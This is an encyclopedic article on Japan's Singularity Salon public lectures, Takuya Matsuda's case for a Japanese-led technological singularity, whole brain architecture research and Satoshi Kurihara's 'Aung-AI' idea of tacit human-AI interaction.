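# Singularity Salon: the Japanese public lectures on the technological singularity and artificial general intelligence

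## What the Singularity Salon is and how it began

Singularity Salon (シンギュラリティサロン) is a Japanese series of public lectures about the technological singularity and the kinds of artificial intelligence that might bring it about. Takuya Matsuda, an astrophysicist and professor emeritus of Kobe University, founded the series in 2015, with sessions in Osaka and Tokyo. Its speakers have included AI researchers, a supercomputer designer and a professor who works on the ethics of brain enhancement. Beyond informing the public, Matsuda wanted the singularity to start in Japan, and he hoped the Salon would bring together the people who could start it.

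### The terms

The technological singularity (技術的特異点) is a hypothesised point after which machine intelligence beyond the human level changes civilisation so fast that nobody can predict its course. In *Wonder and Horror of Coming Technological Singularity and Superintelligence* (2014), Matsuda defined it as the phenomenon, or the moment, at which the capacity of AI surpasses that of all humans combined. In *The Singularity is Near*, a 2015 keynote for the computer-security conference CODE BLUE, he defined it as the time when a superintelligence sets off exponential growth in science and technology and so alters human society. A machine cleverer than all of humanity but left idle in a laboratory would meet the first definition but not the second. Matsuda uses the two interchangeably, presumably because he expects such a machine to speed up science.

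A superintelligence (超知能) is an intelligence far beyond that of humans. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI (汎用人工知能), need only be able to learn and do many kinds of task, roughly as a person can. Its opposite is narrow AI, which is built for one purpose. *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015), an article in the advertising company Dentsu's online newspaper, Dentsu-ho, illustrates the difference with an example from Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who founded the Artificial General Intelligence Society. Goertzel counted the self-driving cars of the time as narrow, because people had programmed them to solve that particular problem. A general system could learn to drive a car and then trucks and motorcycles, and it could solve problems its programmer had never known about. Goertzel added that AGI differs fundamentally from a collection of narrow systems.

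"Narrow" and "general" describe the range of tasks an AI can do, which is easy to confuse with its level of ability. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but was still a narrow system, because it could only play chess. An AGI might be as versatile as an ordinary adult and no more intelligent. Matsuda's threshold for superintelligence is far higher. As Dentsu-ho reported it, an AI must surpass the combined intelligence of all humanity.

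AGI and superintelligence are kinds of machine, while the singularity is an event that Matsuda expects superintelligence to cause. He takes his timetable from Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist who did most to popularise the idea of the singularity. Kurzweil expects AI to reach the human level in 2029 and the singularity to come sixteen years later, in 2045. Matsuda proposed the name "Pre-Singularity" for the period before 2045, and expected narrow AI to put people out of work during it, well before more general AI arrived.

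Matsuda changed how he treated consciousness when classifying AI. In a 2012 article he divided AI into a "weak" kind for special purposes and a "strong" kind with consciousness, which mixes what a machine can do with whether it has an inner life. Five years later, in a discussion recorded for Dentsu in *What is the world's new common sense, "Singularity"?* (Inoue, Saito and colleagues, 2017), he used "strong" and "weak" only for AI with and without consciousness, and "general" and "specialised" for its range. He also stressed that weak AI can perform very well, and that a singularity driven by machines without consciousness would still change the world. The later scheme is more useful because it lets someone take the singularity seriously without first settling what consciousness is.

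The "2045 problem" (2045年問題) is the Japanese name for the question of what becomes of people if computers overtake them by 2045, Kurzweil's date. The phrase comes from the title of Matsuda's 2012 paperback, *The 2045 Problem: The Day Computers Surpass Humans*. Dentsu-ho credits the book with starting serious discussion of the singularity in Japanese popular writing and popularizing the term. Kurzweil's own book, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), had also appeared in Japanese, but its more extravagant passages could repel readers. The Dentsu host of the 2017 discussion admitted that claims about human immortality and a conscious universe had left him "quite put off".

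### Takuya Matsuda

Matsuda, an astrophysicist, came to the subject late and from outside AI. He was born in Osaka in 1943, studied physics at Kyoto University and took his doctorate there in 1970. That year he joined Kyoto's department of aeronautical engineering, where he became associate professor in 1973. His listed fields include fluid dynamics and computer simulation, which suit an engineering department, as well as cosmology and relativity. In 1992 he moved to Kobe University as professor of earth and planetary sciences, and he retired in 2006. He also held visiting positions in Cardiff and at the National Astronomical Observatory of Japan, and headed the Astronomical Society of Japan.

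He seems to have stayed busy in retirement. The biography for his CODE BLUE keynote lists him as president of Japan Skeptics, an association that examines paranormal and pseudoscientific claims, vice-president of the non-profit organisation Einstein (あいんしゅたいん), and a researcher at the Nakanoshima Science Laboratory. His listed interests include the theory of presentation, criticism of pseudoscience, and aikido. One of his books for general readers covers common mistakes in physics. Although he set out to bring the singularity to Japan, his early writing about it shows some of a sceptic's detachment.

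In July 2012 Matsuda introduced readers of the Osaka Science Museum's magazine to Kurzweil in a two-page article, *技術的特異点* ("Technological Singularity"). He began with the worry that the world's population would reach nine or ten billion by mid-century and that the Earth could not support everyone at the standard of living of Japan, America or Europe. He contrasted this with the views of Kurzweil, whom he called an ultra-optimist. He reported Kurzweil's claims that biotechnology would defeat most diseases, that molecule-sized robots in the bloodstream would link brains to computers, and that by mid-century enhanced human intelligence would be a trillion times greater than that of everyone alive today.

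The article ends on a darker note, with Matsuda asking whether the future would look more like Kurzweil's or more like *The Terminator*. He discussed the American military drones then flying over Afghanistan and Pakistan. People still piloted them, but he described research into drones that would fly themselves, decide when to fire, refuel automatically and perhaps stay up for months on nuclear power. He wrote that there would be no way to resist robots like these if they turned against humans, and he called the research a dangerous sign. He did not say which future he expected. He also did not suggest that Japan should try to get there first, but his position shifted over the next three years.

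By the end of 2014 Matsuda was writing for computing professionals. His article *Wonder and Horror* opened a New Year feature on the singularity in the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan. The Japanese title is a pun on the words for "marvel" and "threat", which are both pronounced *kyōi*. In five pages he classified the possible kinds of superintelligence, described the projects then under way, and discussed the dangers and the social and political consequences. He also included his own political views.

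He also kept up small events. On Saturday 1 August 2015 he gave a short talk at a science café near Motomachi Station in Kobe. Kobe University's notice, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (2015), advertised 35 seats and a 1,000 yen charge for a drink and sweets. The Hyogo Science Coalition and the university's Science Shop ran the event, so it was not a Salon session, though the subject was the same. The notice described a superintelligence that would lead civilisation into a utopian or perhaps dystopian phase. It also put the singularity "around 2015", surely a misprint for 2045.

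### The lectures

The Salon was already running by then. According to the Dentsu profile of December 2017, Matsuda had organised it "since 2015", and the numbering of the lectures is consistent with a start early that year. WirelessWire News, a Japanese technology news site, reported on the sessions under the spelling シンギュラリティ・サロン and described the eleventh public lecture as the last of 2015. If the first took place in January or February, Matsuda held about one a month.

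According to his CODE BLUE biography, Matsuda was organising the Salon "for raising Singularity from Japan". He explained this aim more fully in University Journal, a newspaper distributed to high schools and cram schools. Its machine-translated English edition calls the series a "Singularity Talking Party", but this is very probably the Salon, because the article describes the aim in almost the same words as the biography. Matsuda said he felt a sense of crisis about the 2045 problem. He thought Japan was falling far behind in the race to build a superintelligence, and since he had little money to put into it, he would look for people instead. He believed Japan must have a good number of "petit geniuses" scattered around the country, who ought to be able to achieve something if someone gathered them and pooled their ideas.

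This explains why Matsuda chose public lectures as a way to set off a technological revolution, and why he took the idea to a newspaper for school-leavers. Lectures are cheap to run and open to anyone, and they may bring the right listener and speaker together. Matsuda expected little from governments, bureaucrats and large companies in the upheaval he saw coming, just as the shogun's officials had been little use at the end of the Tokugawa period, and he thought the young would do the work. It is unclear whether the scheme found its petit geniuses, since he was describing a hope and named no project that had come out of the meetings.

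Matsuda did name a speaker, Motoaki Saito, a doctor turned supercomputer developer who had given the most recent lecture when Matsuda spoke to University Journal. Saito's machines were central to Matsuda's hopes for Japan. Three later sessions have dated reports in WirelessWire News. The dates below are publication dates, so the lectures may have taken place some days or weeks earlier.

| Lecture | Report published | Speaker | Subject |
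|---|---|---|---|
| 11th | 28 December 2015 | Satoshi Kurihara, University of Electro-Communications | The future of accelerating AI research |
| 12th | 1 March 2016 | Koichi Takahashi, RIKEN | What it would take to reinvent humankind |
| 15th | 28 April 2016 | Tatsuya Mima, Ritsumeikan University | Medical treatment and enhancement of the brain |

The eleventh lecture was the last of 2015, so the next four must have fallen between January and late April 2016, again about one a month, a brisk pace for a retired professor with a small budget. In these reports, an invited specialist gives a public lecture on an announced theme. Kurihara, who was also a visiting researcher at the AI laboratory of the internet company Dwango, spoke about an AI that could communicate with people almost without words. Takahashi led a team at a life-science centre of RIKEN, Japan's large national research institute,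 and covered computing, robotics and biology. Mima discussed how far society should allow people to boost their brains, a subject which shows that Matsuda's idea of the singularity included altered humans as well as intelligent machines. Guests like these also brought expertise the host lacked, as AI research was not among his listed fields.

By September 2015, within its first year, the Salon had inspired the Japanese edition of *WIRED* to hold a singularity summit in Tokyo, where Matsuda was one of the speakers. He was still hosting the Salon in late 2017, when Inoue and colleagues described him as its organiser and a central figure in Japan's singularity community.

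Matsuda has continued to lecture into his eighties. Tohoku University's *Just 5 Years Left Before Human history's Turning Point!?* (2025) announced an hour-long seminar by him on 29 October 2025 at the university's centre for basic research on ageing. Five years from then is 2030, fifteen years before 2045, the date he had made famous in Japan.

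## Matsuda's argument for a singularity that starts in Japan

Matsuda made his case for a Japanese singularity in pieces, in articles, talks and discussions between 2012 and 2017. Put together, it has five premises:

1. Computing power grows exponentially.
2. Computers will therefore soon be powerful enough for AGI, which people can build by working out how the human brain learns.
3. AGI will lead to superintelligence, which will speed up science and technology enormously.
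4. The countries that lead this change will become rich and powerful, and the others will fall behind.
5. Japan can lead in spite of its small budgets if it brings its most gifted people together.

Matsuda wanted a singularity because he saw collapse as the alternative. Matsuda (2014), in *2045年問題* ("The 2045 Problem"), a paper for the annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, argued that fossil fuels and minerals would run out within decades. He dismissed a sustainable society based on renewable energy as a pipe dream, because he thought human society could never stand still. He predicted that by the end of the century, industrial civilisation would either collapse into a new stone age or turn people into something more than human. If those are the only choices, holding back AI is not the safe option. This may explain why he worried about armed drones in 2012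 but was calling for a singularity three years later. But the dilemma depends heavily on his claim about renewable energy, for which he gave no figures.

### Exponential growth

Matsuda started from Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles every one to two years. This growth is exponential, meaning that the number multiplies by the same factor in every equal period, so each gain is larger than the last. Kurzweil extended the observation to many other technologies and called the result the law of accelerating returns.

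Motoaki Saito, the supercomputer developer, gave some figures at *WIRED*'s Tokyo summit in September 2015. As Dentsu-ho reported them, computer performance in 2011 was a trillion times that of the first microprocessor, the Intel 4004 of 1971, and would reach 1,126 trillion times by 2021. These are exactly the numbers that come from doubling once a year, which suggests that Saito assumed the rate instead of measuring it. Doubling every two years also fits Moore's law as Matsuda stated it, but the results are very different:

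| Doubling time | Growth from 1971 to 2011 | Growth from 1971 to 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion times | 2⁵⁰, about 1,126 trillion times |
| Two years | 2²⁰, about 1 million times | 2²⁵, about 34 million times |

In a fifty-year forecast, a figure that doubles every year grows 1,024-fold in the last ten years alone. But the forecast is very sensitive to the doubling time, and doubling every two years instead makes the final figure 34 million times smaller.

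The obvious objection is that exponential growth has to stop somewhere. Matsuda's 2012 article included a graph of the shrinking intervals between major events, from the early universe to modern technology. He noted that if the line continued, innovations would arrive every few minutes or seconds by the middle of this century. People probably could not build or use innovations that quickly, so the line must presumably bend before then. In slides for a March 2017 symposium of the Japan Science and Technology Agency, Saito listed the end of Moore's law among the problems facing supercomputer designers. He proposed stacking memory chips on top of processors and using each generation of supercomputers to design the next.

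A more recent objection ends up supporting Matsuda's argument. In *AIシステムの進化速度は指数関数を超えている* ("AI systems are evolving faster than exponentially"), Nakashima and Tsuda (2025) pointed out that Kurzweil's argument from Moore's law covers only chips, not the programs that run on them, and concluded that AI progresses faster than exponentially. Spending has also sped up AI progress. By 2025 the computing power that developers used to train AI was growing about 4.6-fold a year, much faster than chips improve, because companies kept buying more chips. This premise has therefore held up well for AI, though partly because of spending, which favours rich countries and companies.

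### From fast computers to superintelligence

Kurzweil's date of 2045 comes from a calculation quoted by Masahiko Tsukamoto, a computer scientist at Kobe University, in his introduction to the 2015 magazine feature whose first article was Matsuda's. Kurzweil wrote that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. A trillion dollars a year would then buy a billion times as much, or 10³⁵ calculations per second, which Kurzweil called about a billion times the intelligence of everyone alive today. That puts all of humanity at about 10²⁶ calculations per second, or about 10¹⁶ per person for a population of roughly ten billion.

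The calculation treats intelligence as a number of calculations per second. If the brain needs a thousand times more than Kurzweil thought, ten more yearly doublings make up the difference, so the predicted date moves by only ten years. The prediction is much less reliable if speed and intelligence are different things. Saito conceded in his slides that a mouse's brain would not become more intelligent by running a hundred times faster.

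Matsuda also thought that speed was not enough. In the 2017 discussion that Inoue and colleagues held for Dentsu, he said that AGI was extremely difficult and that someone would first have to decipher the "master algorithm" of the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer. His 2014 paper described how such a machine might start out as ignorant as a baby and learn through education, like HAL 9000 in the film *2001*. It would have a robotic or virtual body so that it could experience the world as infants do when they crawl about and put things in their mouths.

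Kaori Ishida (2018), who works on philosophy at Komazawa Women's University, objected to the whole approach in *自我の解消* ("The Dissolution of the Self"). She thought it unreasonable to place the singularity, whether in 2045 or any other year, on a line extended from existing AI theory and technology. Matsuda could reply that he was expecting a new discovery, so he was not simply extending the line. But he would then lose his timetable, because he can use exponential growth to predict when the hardware will be ready, but it is little help in predicting when someone will find the algorithm.

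The step from AGI to a transformed world looks stronger. Tsukamoto argued that if machines can surpass human intelligence, they will go on to advance science. Saito described how this might work. An AI engine a thousand times faster than those of the day would find patterns too complex for people to notice and use them to generate huge numbers of hypotheses. A supercomputer, also a thousand times faster than those of the day, would then test the hypotheses by simulation. For example, he wanted to simulate an entire fusion reactor over and over.

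Simulation cannot replace experiment where scientists do not yet know the underlying laws, and a clinical trial takes time however clever its designer. This objection concerns the speed of the change more than its direction. According to Dentsu-ho, the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel told the same Tokyo summit that the median expert forecast was 2040 for AGI and 2060 for superintelligence. He thought getting from AGI to superintelligence would take less time than that.

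### The race between countries

Matsuda's talk at the summit was mostly about Japan's position. According to Dentsu-ho, he said that countries which achieved the singularity would gain immense power while the rest would sink to the level of developing nations. He compared this to the Industrial Revolution, which had divided the world into developed and developing countries. He said the ratio of research investment in the United States, Europe and Japan was 100 to 10 to 1, and that if this continued, "Japan's defeat is certain". By 2017 he was saying that a nation which monopolised the master algorithm would dominate the world's politics, economy and military affairs.

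Tomohiro Inoue, an economist at Komazawa University, gave an economic argument for this in the Dentsu discussion. According to Inoue and colleagues, growth in his model of the present "mechanised economy" eventually settles at around 2% a year in every country. In a "pure mechanised economy", where AGI can take over almost every occupation, the growth rate keeps rising even if technology progresses at a constant pace. A country that makes the change early would therefore keep pulling further ahead.

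Japan's own history is a good argument against Matsuda's conclusion. The country industrialised about a century after Britain and still became one of the richest in the world. His conclusion holds only if the leaders in AI stay ahead, either by keeping the algorithm secret or by improving it faster than others can copy it. Matsuda spoke of a monopoly but did not explain how a country would keep one.

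Matsuda also wanted a Japanese AI for a reason unrelated to wealth. In the 2014 paper, he argued that facts are the same whoever builds a machine, but that values differ between nations and form in conversation with one's parents. He expected Westerners to raise an AI with Christian values, and the Chinese to raise one to see China as the centre of the world. He therefore thought Japan might need its own strong AI with *Yamato-damashii*, the traditional term for the Japanese spirit. He seems to have assumed that an AI would learn the values its teachers intended.

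### Saito's computer and Japan's chances

Saito, a former radiologist with twenty years' experience of complex hardware, was Matsuda's main evidence that Japan could win without much money. Matsuda told the summit that Saito's small company, PEZY Computing, had built two supercomputers in 2014, one in seven months and then another in four. Dentsu-ho reported that the company had also taken the top three places on the Green500, which ranks supercomputers by performance per watt.

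Saito had two larger machines in mind. One was an exascale supercomputer, capable of 10¹⁸ calculations per second, a hundred times as many as Japan's K computer. The other was to imitate the brain, with 100 billion processing cores in place of neurons and 100 trillion connections in place of synapses. He hoped to fit the equivalent of one human brain into 800 cubic centimetres. To pack the parts so tightly, he planned to use extremely thin chips and magnetic coupling, which lets stacked chips exchange data without wires. Matsuda relied on the brain-like machine because electronic circuits work far faster than neurons, so a computer built like a brain might far outthink a person.

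A perfect copy of the brain's dimensions would still have needed the master algorithm. Matsuda planned for Saito to build the hardware while others wrote the software, which was the harder half of the problem. He had not yet found those people, and he told the audience, "I want you young people to create the software". Inoue doubted that hardware was the right half to start with, observing that Microsoft dominated the personal computer industry with its operating system while the manufacturers of the machines made little profit.

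By March 2017 Saito's group had made six supercomputers cooled by immersion in liquid, and had lent five of them to national research institutions. The four companies for which Saito gave staff numbers had about a hundred employees between them. One of them, Deep Insights, dated from June 2016 and was developing a dedicated AI engine. Saito's slides also set out a plan for his processors:

| | PEZY-SC (2014) | PEZY-SC4 (planned for 2020) |
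|---|---|---|
| Cores | 1,024 | 16,192 |
| Calculations per second | 1.5 trillion | 52.5 trillion |
| Power | 100 watts | 640 watts |

The planned chip would have been 35 times as fast after six years, doubling in speed about every fourteen months. It would also have used more than six times as much power, so its performance per watt would have risen only about five and a half times. Saito would still have been very far from building the brain-like computer, even though cores designed to imitate neurons could be much simpler than this chip's. Reaching 100 billion cores would have taken over six million of these chips and about four gigawatts of electricity, roughly the output of four large nuclear reactors.

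He thought the exascale machine was close, and he wanted it to be the first in the world. According to the slides, it was technically possible in 2018, four years before the planned date for Japan's official successor to the K computer. The first exascale computer on the TOP500, the main ranking of supercomputers, was the American machine Frontier, in 2022.

Matsuda's faith in gifted individuals had some support in Japan. In *人工知能の近未来* ("The Near Future of Artificial Intelligence"), for which the policy institute NIRA (2015) asked experts about AI, the researcher Masakazu Kobayashi recommended developing individual ability over giant projects. Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo thought Japan had a chance of winning in AI, but he had a different area of AI in mind from Matsuda. He told the *WIRED* summit that Google and Amazon were strong wherever AI depended on collecting data, and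 that Japanese companies had better prospects with machines that see and move, in factories, farming and construction.

Matsuda's own examples weaken his argument. In the Dentsu discussion, he said the world had entered an age of "brain capitalism", in which companies fight over exceptional people, and he cited Google's purchase of the British AI company DeepMind to get its founder, Demis Hassabis. If talent decides the race and rich companies can buy it, a small budget is still a serious handicap. Saito's exascale computer was also supposed to be possible by 2020 only "with sufficient funding".

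### How Matsuda's dates moved

Matsuda mostly borrowed his dates from Kurzweil. In 2012 he reported Kurzweil's prediction that a computer would pass the Turing test by the mid-2020s, meaning that a person questioning it could not tell it from a human. In the 2014 conference paper he dated this to 2029 and the singularity to 2045, but warned readers not to take 2029 too strictly. He kept to both dates at the *WIRED* summit.

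Matsuda was bolder in his CODE BLUE keynote of the same year, promising to discuss the possibility that a singularity would begin in Japan in the 2020s, "much earlier than the year 2045". He probably had Saito's schedule in mind, since he also promised a roadmap for developing superintelligence in Japan. In the Dentsu discussion two years later, however, he returned to 2045, when he expected people to have become immortal.

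Matsuda's 2025 lecture at Tohoku University was about a turning point five years away. He may have moved his date for the singularity forward by fifteen years, or he may still have been following Kurzweil, whose date for human-level AI had always been 2029. The lecture's title, which refers to AI "overcoming" humans, would fit either reading and does not mention Japan.

### Benefits and dangers

Matsuda hoped that machines would do the work that slaves did in ancient Greece and Rome, leaving people as free for learning, sport and hobbies as the citizens were. He expected people who worked closely with narrow AI to become more capable even before AGI arrived, and pointed out in 2014 that the strongest chess players of the time were teams of humans and computers. In the Inoue and colleagues discussion, he said that an immortal person could still be killed by a car, so he foresaw an age of "100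 million total shut-ins" who stayed at home to be safe.

Matsuda thought unemployment was the most pressing danger. In the 2014 paper he described two earlier waves, one beginning with the Industrial Revolution and the other with the factory robots of the 1980s. New jobs eventually appeared both times. He expected the next wave to hit office workers as well as drivers and labourers, and to come too quickly for them to learn new trades. Robots could in principle make everyone rich, but he observed that under capitalism a few people were keeping the gains, and he thought reforming the social system would be extremely difficult.

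By 2017 Matsuda was more worried about inequality of intelligence. He drew on the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had written about a future class of people with no economic or political use. The rich might connect AI to their brains and reach an IQ of 1,000 while everyone else stayed at 100, which Matsuda called unbearable. He proposed that the government implant a "basic intelligence" in the brains of newborns whose families wanted it, rather like a vaccination. This would set a minimum but would not stop the rich from buying more.

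Matsuda also took seriously the idea that AI might destroy humanity. His article for the Information Processing Society of Japan had "threat" in its title. In the conference paper of the same year, he compared the American military's combat robots to Skynet, the system that turns on humans in the *Terminator* films, and said nobody could guarantee that the robots would not malfunction. He also cited Australian AI researcher Hugo de Garis's prediction that people would build godlike machines later this century and that the machines would wipe them out.

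Matsuda still did not think anyone should stop developing AGI. In the Dentsu discussion, he said that a prominent Japanese researcher who wanted to ban it was poorly informed. He argued that people feared conscious AI, which the singularity did not require. He added that the United States, China and others would continue even if Japan banned AGI.

His point about other countries is a good argument against a ban in Japan alone, but it does not rule out an international ban. His point about consciousness is weaker, because the self-flying drones that had alarmed him in 2012 did not need to be conscious to kill people, and a machine powerful enough to transform civilisation could presumably do great harm without being conscious either.

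### The forecast at the end of 2026

Matsuda said that the United States and China would carry on regardless of what Japan did, and he was right that the countries investing most would lead. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, the highest score so far on its index of AI capabilities. Another American model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, held the previous record. The best models that anyone can download and run are Chinese, and they are some months behind the leading American ones.

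He predicted the method less accurately. The leading systems are large language models, which first learn by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. Their developers did not have to decipher the cerebral cortex or build a computer with as many cores as the brain has neurons. This also weakens Ishida's objection, because existing methods have achieved a lot with more computing power, more data and many improvements. But these methods still have clear limits. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task.

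Matsuda's five-year forecast no longer looks eccentric. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of its rapid progress in mathematics. The researcher Ege Erdil expected a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published the same month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040, ten years after Matsuda's turning point and five years before Kurzweil's singularity.

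## What the speakers said about building and enhancing minds

Koichi Takahashi of RIKEN, who gave the Salon's twelfth lecture, wanted to build a mind by copying the layout of the brain. He spoke about what it would take to "reinvent humankind". WirelessWire News used its headline for a more practical point, that Japan would have to train people who understood whole brain architecture (全脳アーキテクチャ). This Japanese research approach to AGI combines learning modules modelled on the parts of the brain and their connections.

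### Whole brain architecture

Hiroshi Yamakawa, then head of Dwango's AI laboratory, set out the central hypothesis in the lecture slides *全脳アーキテクチャ・アプローチ* (2017) ("The Whole Brain Architecture Approach"). He proposed that the brain consists of machine learners, each with a well-defined function, joined in a fixed way. Engineers who join artificial learners in the same way should then be able to build a machine with general intelligence at or above the human level. The work has four steps:

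1. Divide the brain into parts, such as the cortex and the hippocampus.
2. Work out what each part does, and find a machine-learning method that does the same.
3. Connect these modules according to a plan taken from neuroscience.
4. Train the whole system in a real or simulated environment, and add detail where it falls short.

Yuuji Ichisugi, a researcher at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, suggested candidates for the second step. Ichisugi (2015) listed them in *全脳アーキテクチャと大脳皮質モデル BESOM の実用化研究の構想*, a plan for putting the approach into practice:

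| Part of the brain | Some of what it does | Candidate methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex | Perception, movement, thought | Bayesian networks and other methods that find structure in data |
| Basal ganglia and amygdala | Learning from reward, emotion | Reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards |
| Cerebellum | Smooth, well-timed movement | Perceptrons and liquid state machines, two kinds of neural network |
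| Hippocampus | Memory of events | Autoassociative networks, which recover a whole pattern from a fragment |

He was less sure about particular areas of the cortex. He matched the visual area with deep learning, but put question marks beside his suggestions for the language areas and the prefrontal cortex, which handles planning. These gaps matter because humans differ most from other animals in those areas.

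The third step matters because modules can be connected in many ways. Ten modules have 90 possible one-way links between them, and each link can be present or absent, so there are 2⁹⁰ possible wiring plans, or about 10²⁷, which is too many to try. Yamakawa therefore wanted to start from the connectome, the map of the brain's connections, at the scale of regions rather than single cells. He cited a 2014 map of the mouse brain, but mice have no language, so their wiring can guide only part of the design.

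Takahashi worked on whole brain architecture. Hitachi's *「人工知能の経済学」視点で考える第4次産業革命* (2016), a report of a talk he gave in August 2016, explains how this differs from whole brain emulation. Emulation means recording a brain's entire network of neurons and synapses and reproducing it in software. It needs little theory of what the parts do, provided the scan and the model of each neuron are accurate enough. A whole brain architecture needs far less data and computing power, so its builders would not need a computer like Saito's, with a core for every neuron, but they have to know what each part is for.

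The expected dates also differed. In *汎用人工知能の研究動向* ("Research Trends in AGI"), Arakawa, Yamakawa and Ichise (2014) cited a forecast of emulation around the middle of the century, while the Hitachi report gives about 2030 for whole brain architecture. Takahashi had done very detailed modelling as a student, when he developed E-Cell, a simulator of an entire living cell, but Yamakawa's policy for the brain was to begin with the coarsest possible model.

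Takahashi acknowledged that nobody had proved the approach would work. Hitachi reported that it depends on three hypotheses, one of which is that the brain is modular. Takahashi said this held at a large scale, but the boundaries became hard to draw at a small one. His evidence included the finding that almost any place in the cortex can be reached from any other in two steps along the brain's connections. This seems to merit some caution, because a network with such short paths may also be hard to separate into modules.

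Another hypothesis is that each part works as a learner whose function someone can write down. The last is that human-like cognition emerges when the learners work together. This is probably the riskiest, because recognising an object is very different from deciding what to do about it. Takahashi also warned that combining many learners creates problems beyond ordinary software engineering.

Yamakawa also had doubts. He pointed out that engineers had often copied single features from nature, such as the water-repellent surface of the lotus leaf. But on a chart of such borrowings, he put "no actual examples?" in the place for technology copied from a whole living system.

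### The study group and the shortage of people

Takahashi's call for training came out of an existing movement. In the summer of 2013, Yamakawa, Ichisugi and Yutaka Matsuo began discussing whether advances in deep learning and neuroscience had made a brain-like AI possible. They started a study group at the end of the year. Yamakawa told Dentsu-ho in August 2015 that Dwango's chairman, Nobuo Kawakami, had come to the third meeting, and that this led to the company's AI laboratory.

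The group met sixteen times between December 2013 and October 2016, with about 200 people each time. Its Facebook group had more than 3,600 members. Younger members formed their own group in 2014. Yamakawa then became head of a non-profit, the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, with Matsuo and Takahashi as his deputies. The Initiative ran hackathons, shared its code, and hoped to build a community of 10,000 engineers. One of its projects was a simulated world in which an AI could spend the first thousand days of its "childhood".

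The method requires training because a neuroscientist may know a great deal about the hippocampus without knowing which details would help an engineer, and the engineer may not know what to ask. Arakawa and colleagues therefore argued that specialists should learn the basics of one another's fields as well as collaborate. Like Matsuda, the study group wanted to gather scattered talent, but it had a definite design for people to work on.

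### Where the approach stands

In 2015, after a year and a half of the study group, Ichisugi had the impression that there was no major obstacle to imitating the architecture of the whole brain. Ten years later, he had a design but not a complete working system. Ichisugi, Naoto Takahashi and colleagues (2025) presented the design in *強化学習で行動・推論・対話の制御プログラムを獲得する脳型AGIアーキテクチャの設計*, slides on a brain-like AGI that learns to act, reason and converse.

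The design is a very simplified version of the prefrontal cortex and the areas around it. It has a store of memories, a small workspace for the current situation and goal, and a set of rules. In each cycle, perhaps a fifth of a second long, the system finds the rules that match the situation and follows the one with the highest learned value. It can also reuse skills. Changing a light bulb and cutting a branch both involve putting up a ladder, so the system should have to learn that step only once.

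The team had confirmed that the individual components worked at a basic level, but had not yet built a demonstration of the whole architecture. One test task, carrying a key to a box and obtaining some gold, was far simpler than what human-level AI would have to do. Ichisugi planned to retire in March 2026, at the end of the financial year, and hoped that other researchers would build on the framework.

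Ichisugi based his case for the brain-like route partly on the weaknesses of large language models. He argued that they were poor at mathematical reasoning and that larger models and longer thinking would not fix this. That argument looked much weaker within two months of his talk, when experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, reaching the gold-medal standard. His other criticisms, such as the models' difficulty in continually acquiring new knowledge through conversation and reading, do not depend on mathematics.

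Whole brain architecture now looks very unlikely to produce AGI by the 2030 date, although another approach may still do so. The research community is still active, and SIG-AGI (2025), the Japanese research group on AGI, held its thirtieth meeting in August 2025, where Yamakawa moderated a panel on machine ethics. By then he had also proposed a new purpose for brain-like AI, as a bridge between people and superintelligence.

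### Aung-AI

Satoshi Kurihara's eleventh lecture was about how an AI should behave towards the person beside it. He called his design "Aung-AI", after *a-un no kokyū* (あうんの呼吸), the Japanese expression for two people who act in step without needing to speak.

The title of a technical report from the same year, *Constructing AGI enabling "Breathing Aung" Human-AI Interaction* (2015), links this kind of interaction to general intelligence. The connection makes sense because an unspoken wish could concern almost anything. For example, a system that only controls the heating couldn't help someone who wanted to be left alone.

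Kurihara later described what such an AI would need. In *汎用AI実現のための鍵となる自律性とマルチモーダル性についての考察* (2017) ("Autonomy and Multimodality as Keys to General AI"), he and colleagues at the University of Electro-Communications proposed a general AI with many layers and a network linking different types of information. It would choose its behaviour by a multi-agent method, in which many smaller programs interact. This method is flexible but hard to predict. Kurihara later warned that trading programs can crash a market together even when each one follows its rules.

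About five years after the lecture, Kurihara explained the human side of the idea in an essay on living with AI, *AI 脅威論の正体と人と AI との共生*. With most technology, a person has to ask for a service. An "ambient computing" system continually watches the person, predicts what they will do, and provides the right service at the right moment without being asked. Kurihara thought AI would need autonomy to do this, meaning that it would have a goal and choose or learn actions to achieve it. By his definition, a robot vacuum cleaner is only automatic, even if it looks purposeful.

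Suppose a woman comes home late, drops her bag and lies down on the sofa without a word. On nine of the last ten such evenings she wanted quiet, so the AI silences her phone. But tonight she is waiting for a hospital to call about her father. The AI has read her mood correctly but does not know about the call.

A better AI would also consider how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a quiet evening is worth 1 and missing the call is worth −50. If the AI is 90% sure that she wants quiet, silencing the phone has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 50, or −4.1. It should only silence the phone if it is more than about 98% sure. Otherwise it would do better to ask, which takes only a few seconds but gives up the wordless understanding the design was meant to achieve. Tacit help therefore suits small, reversible things like dimming the lights.

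Learning from her reactions is difficult too. If she does not complain, she may be satisfied, or she may not have noticed that the phone was off. An AI that counts silence as approval could become more confident in a bad habit.

Kurihara's experience shows how hard it is to guess what people want. He worked on a project in which an AI generated plots for a new comic in the style of Osamu Tezuka, the creator of *Astro Boy*. Although the developers could have asked the creative team what it wanted, they expected it to choose the most coherent plots. The team found those monotonous and preferred the stranger ones. The finished comic was based on a plot that combined a philosopher, an actor, Greece and Hibiya, a district of Tokyo.

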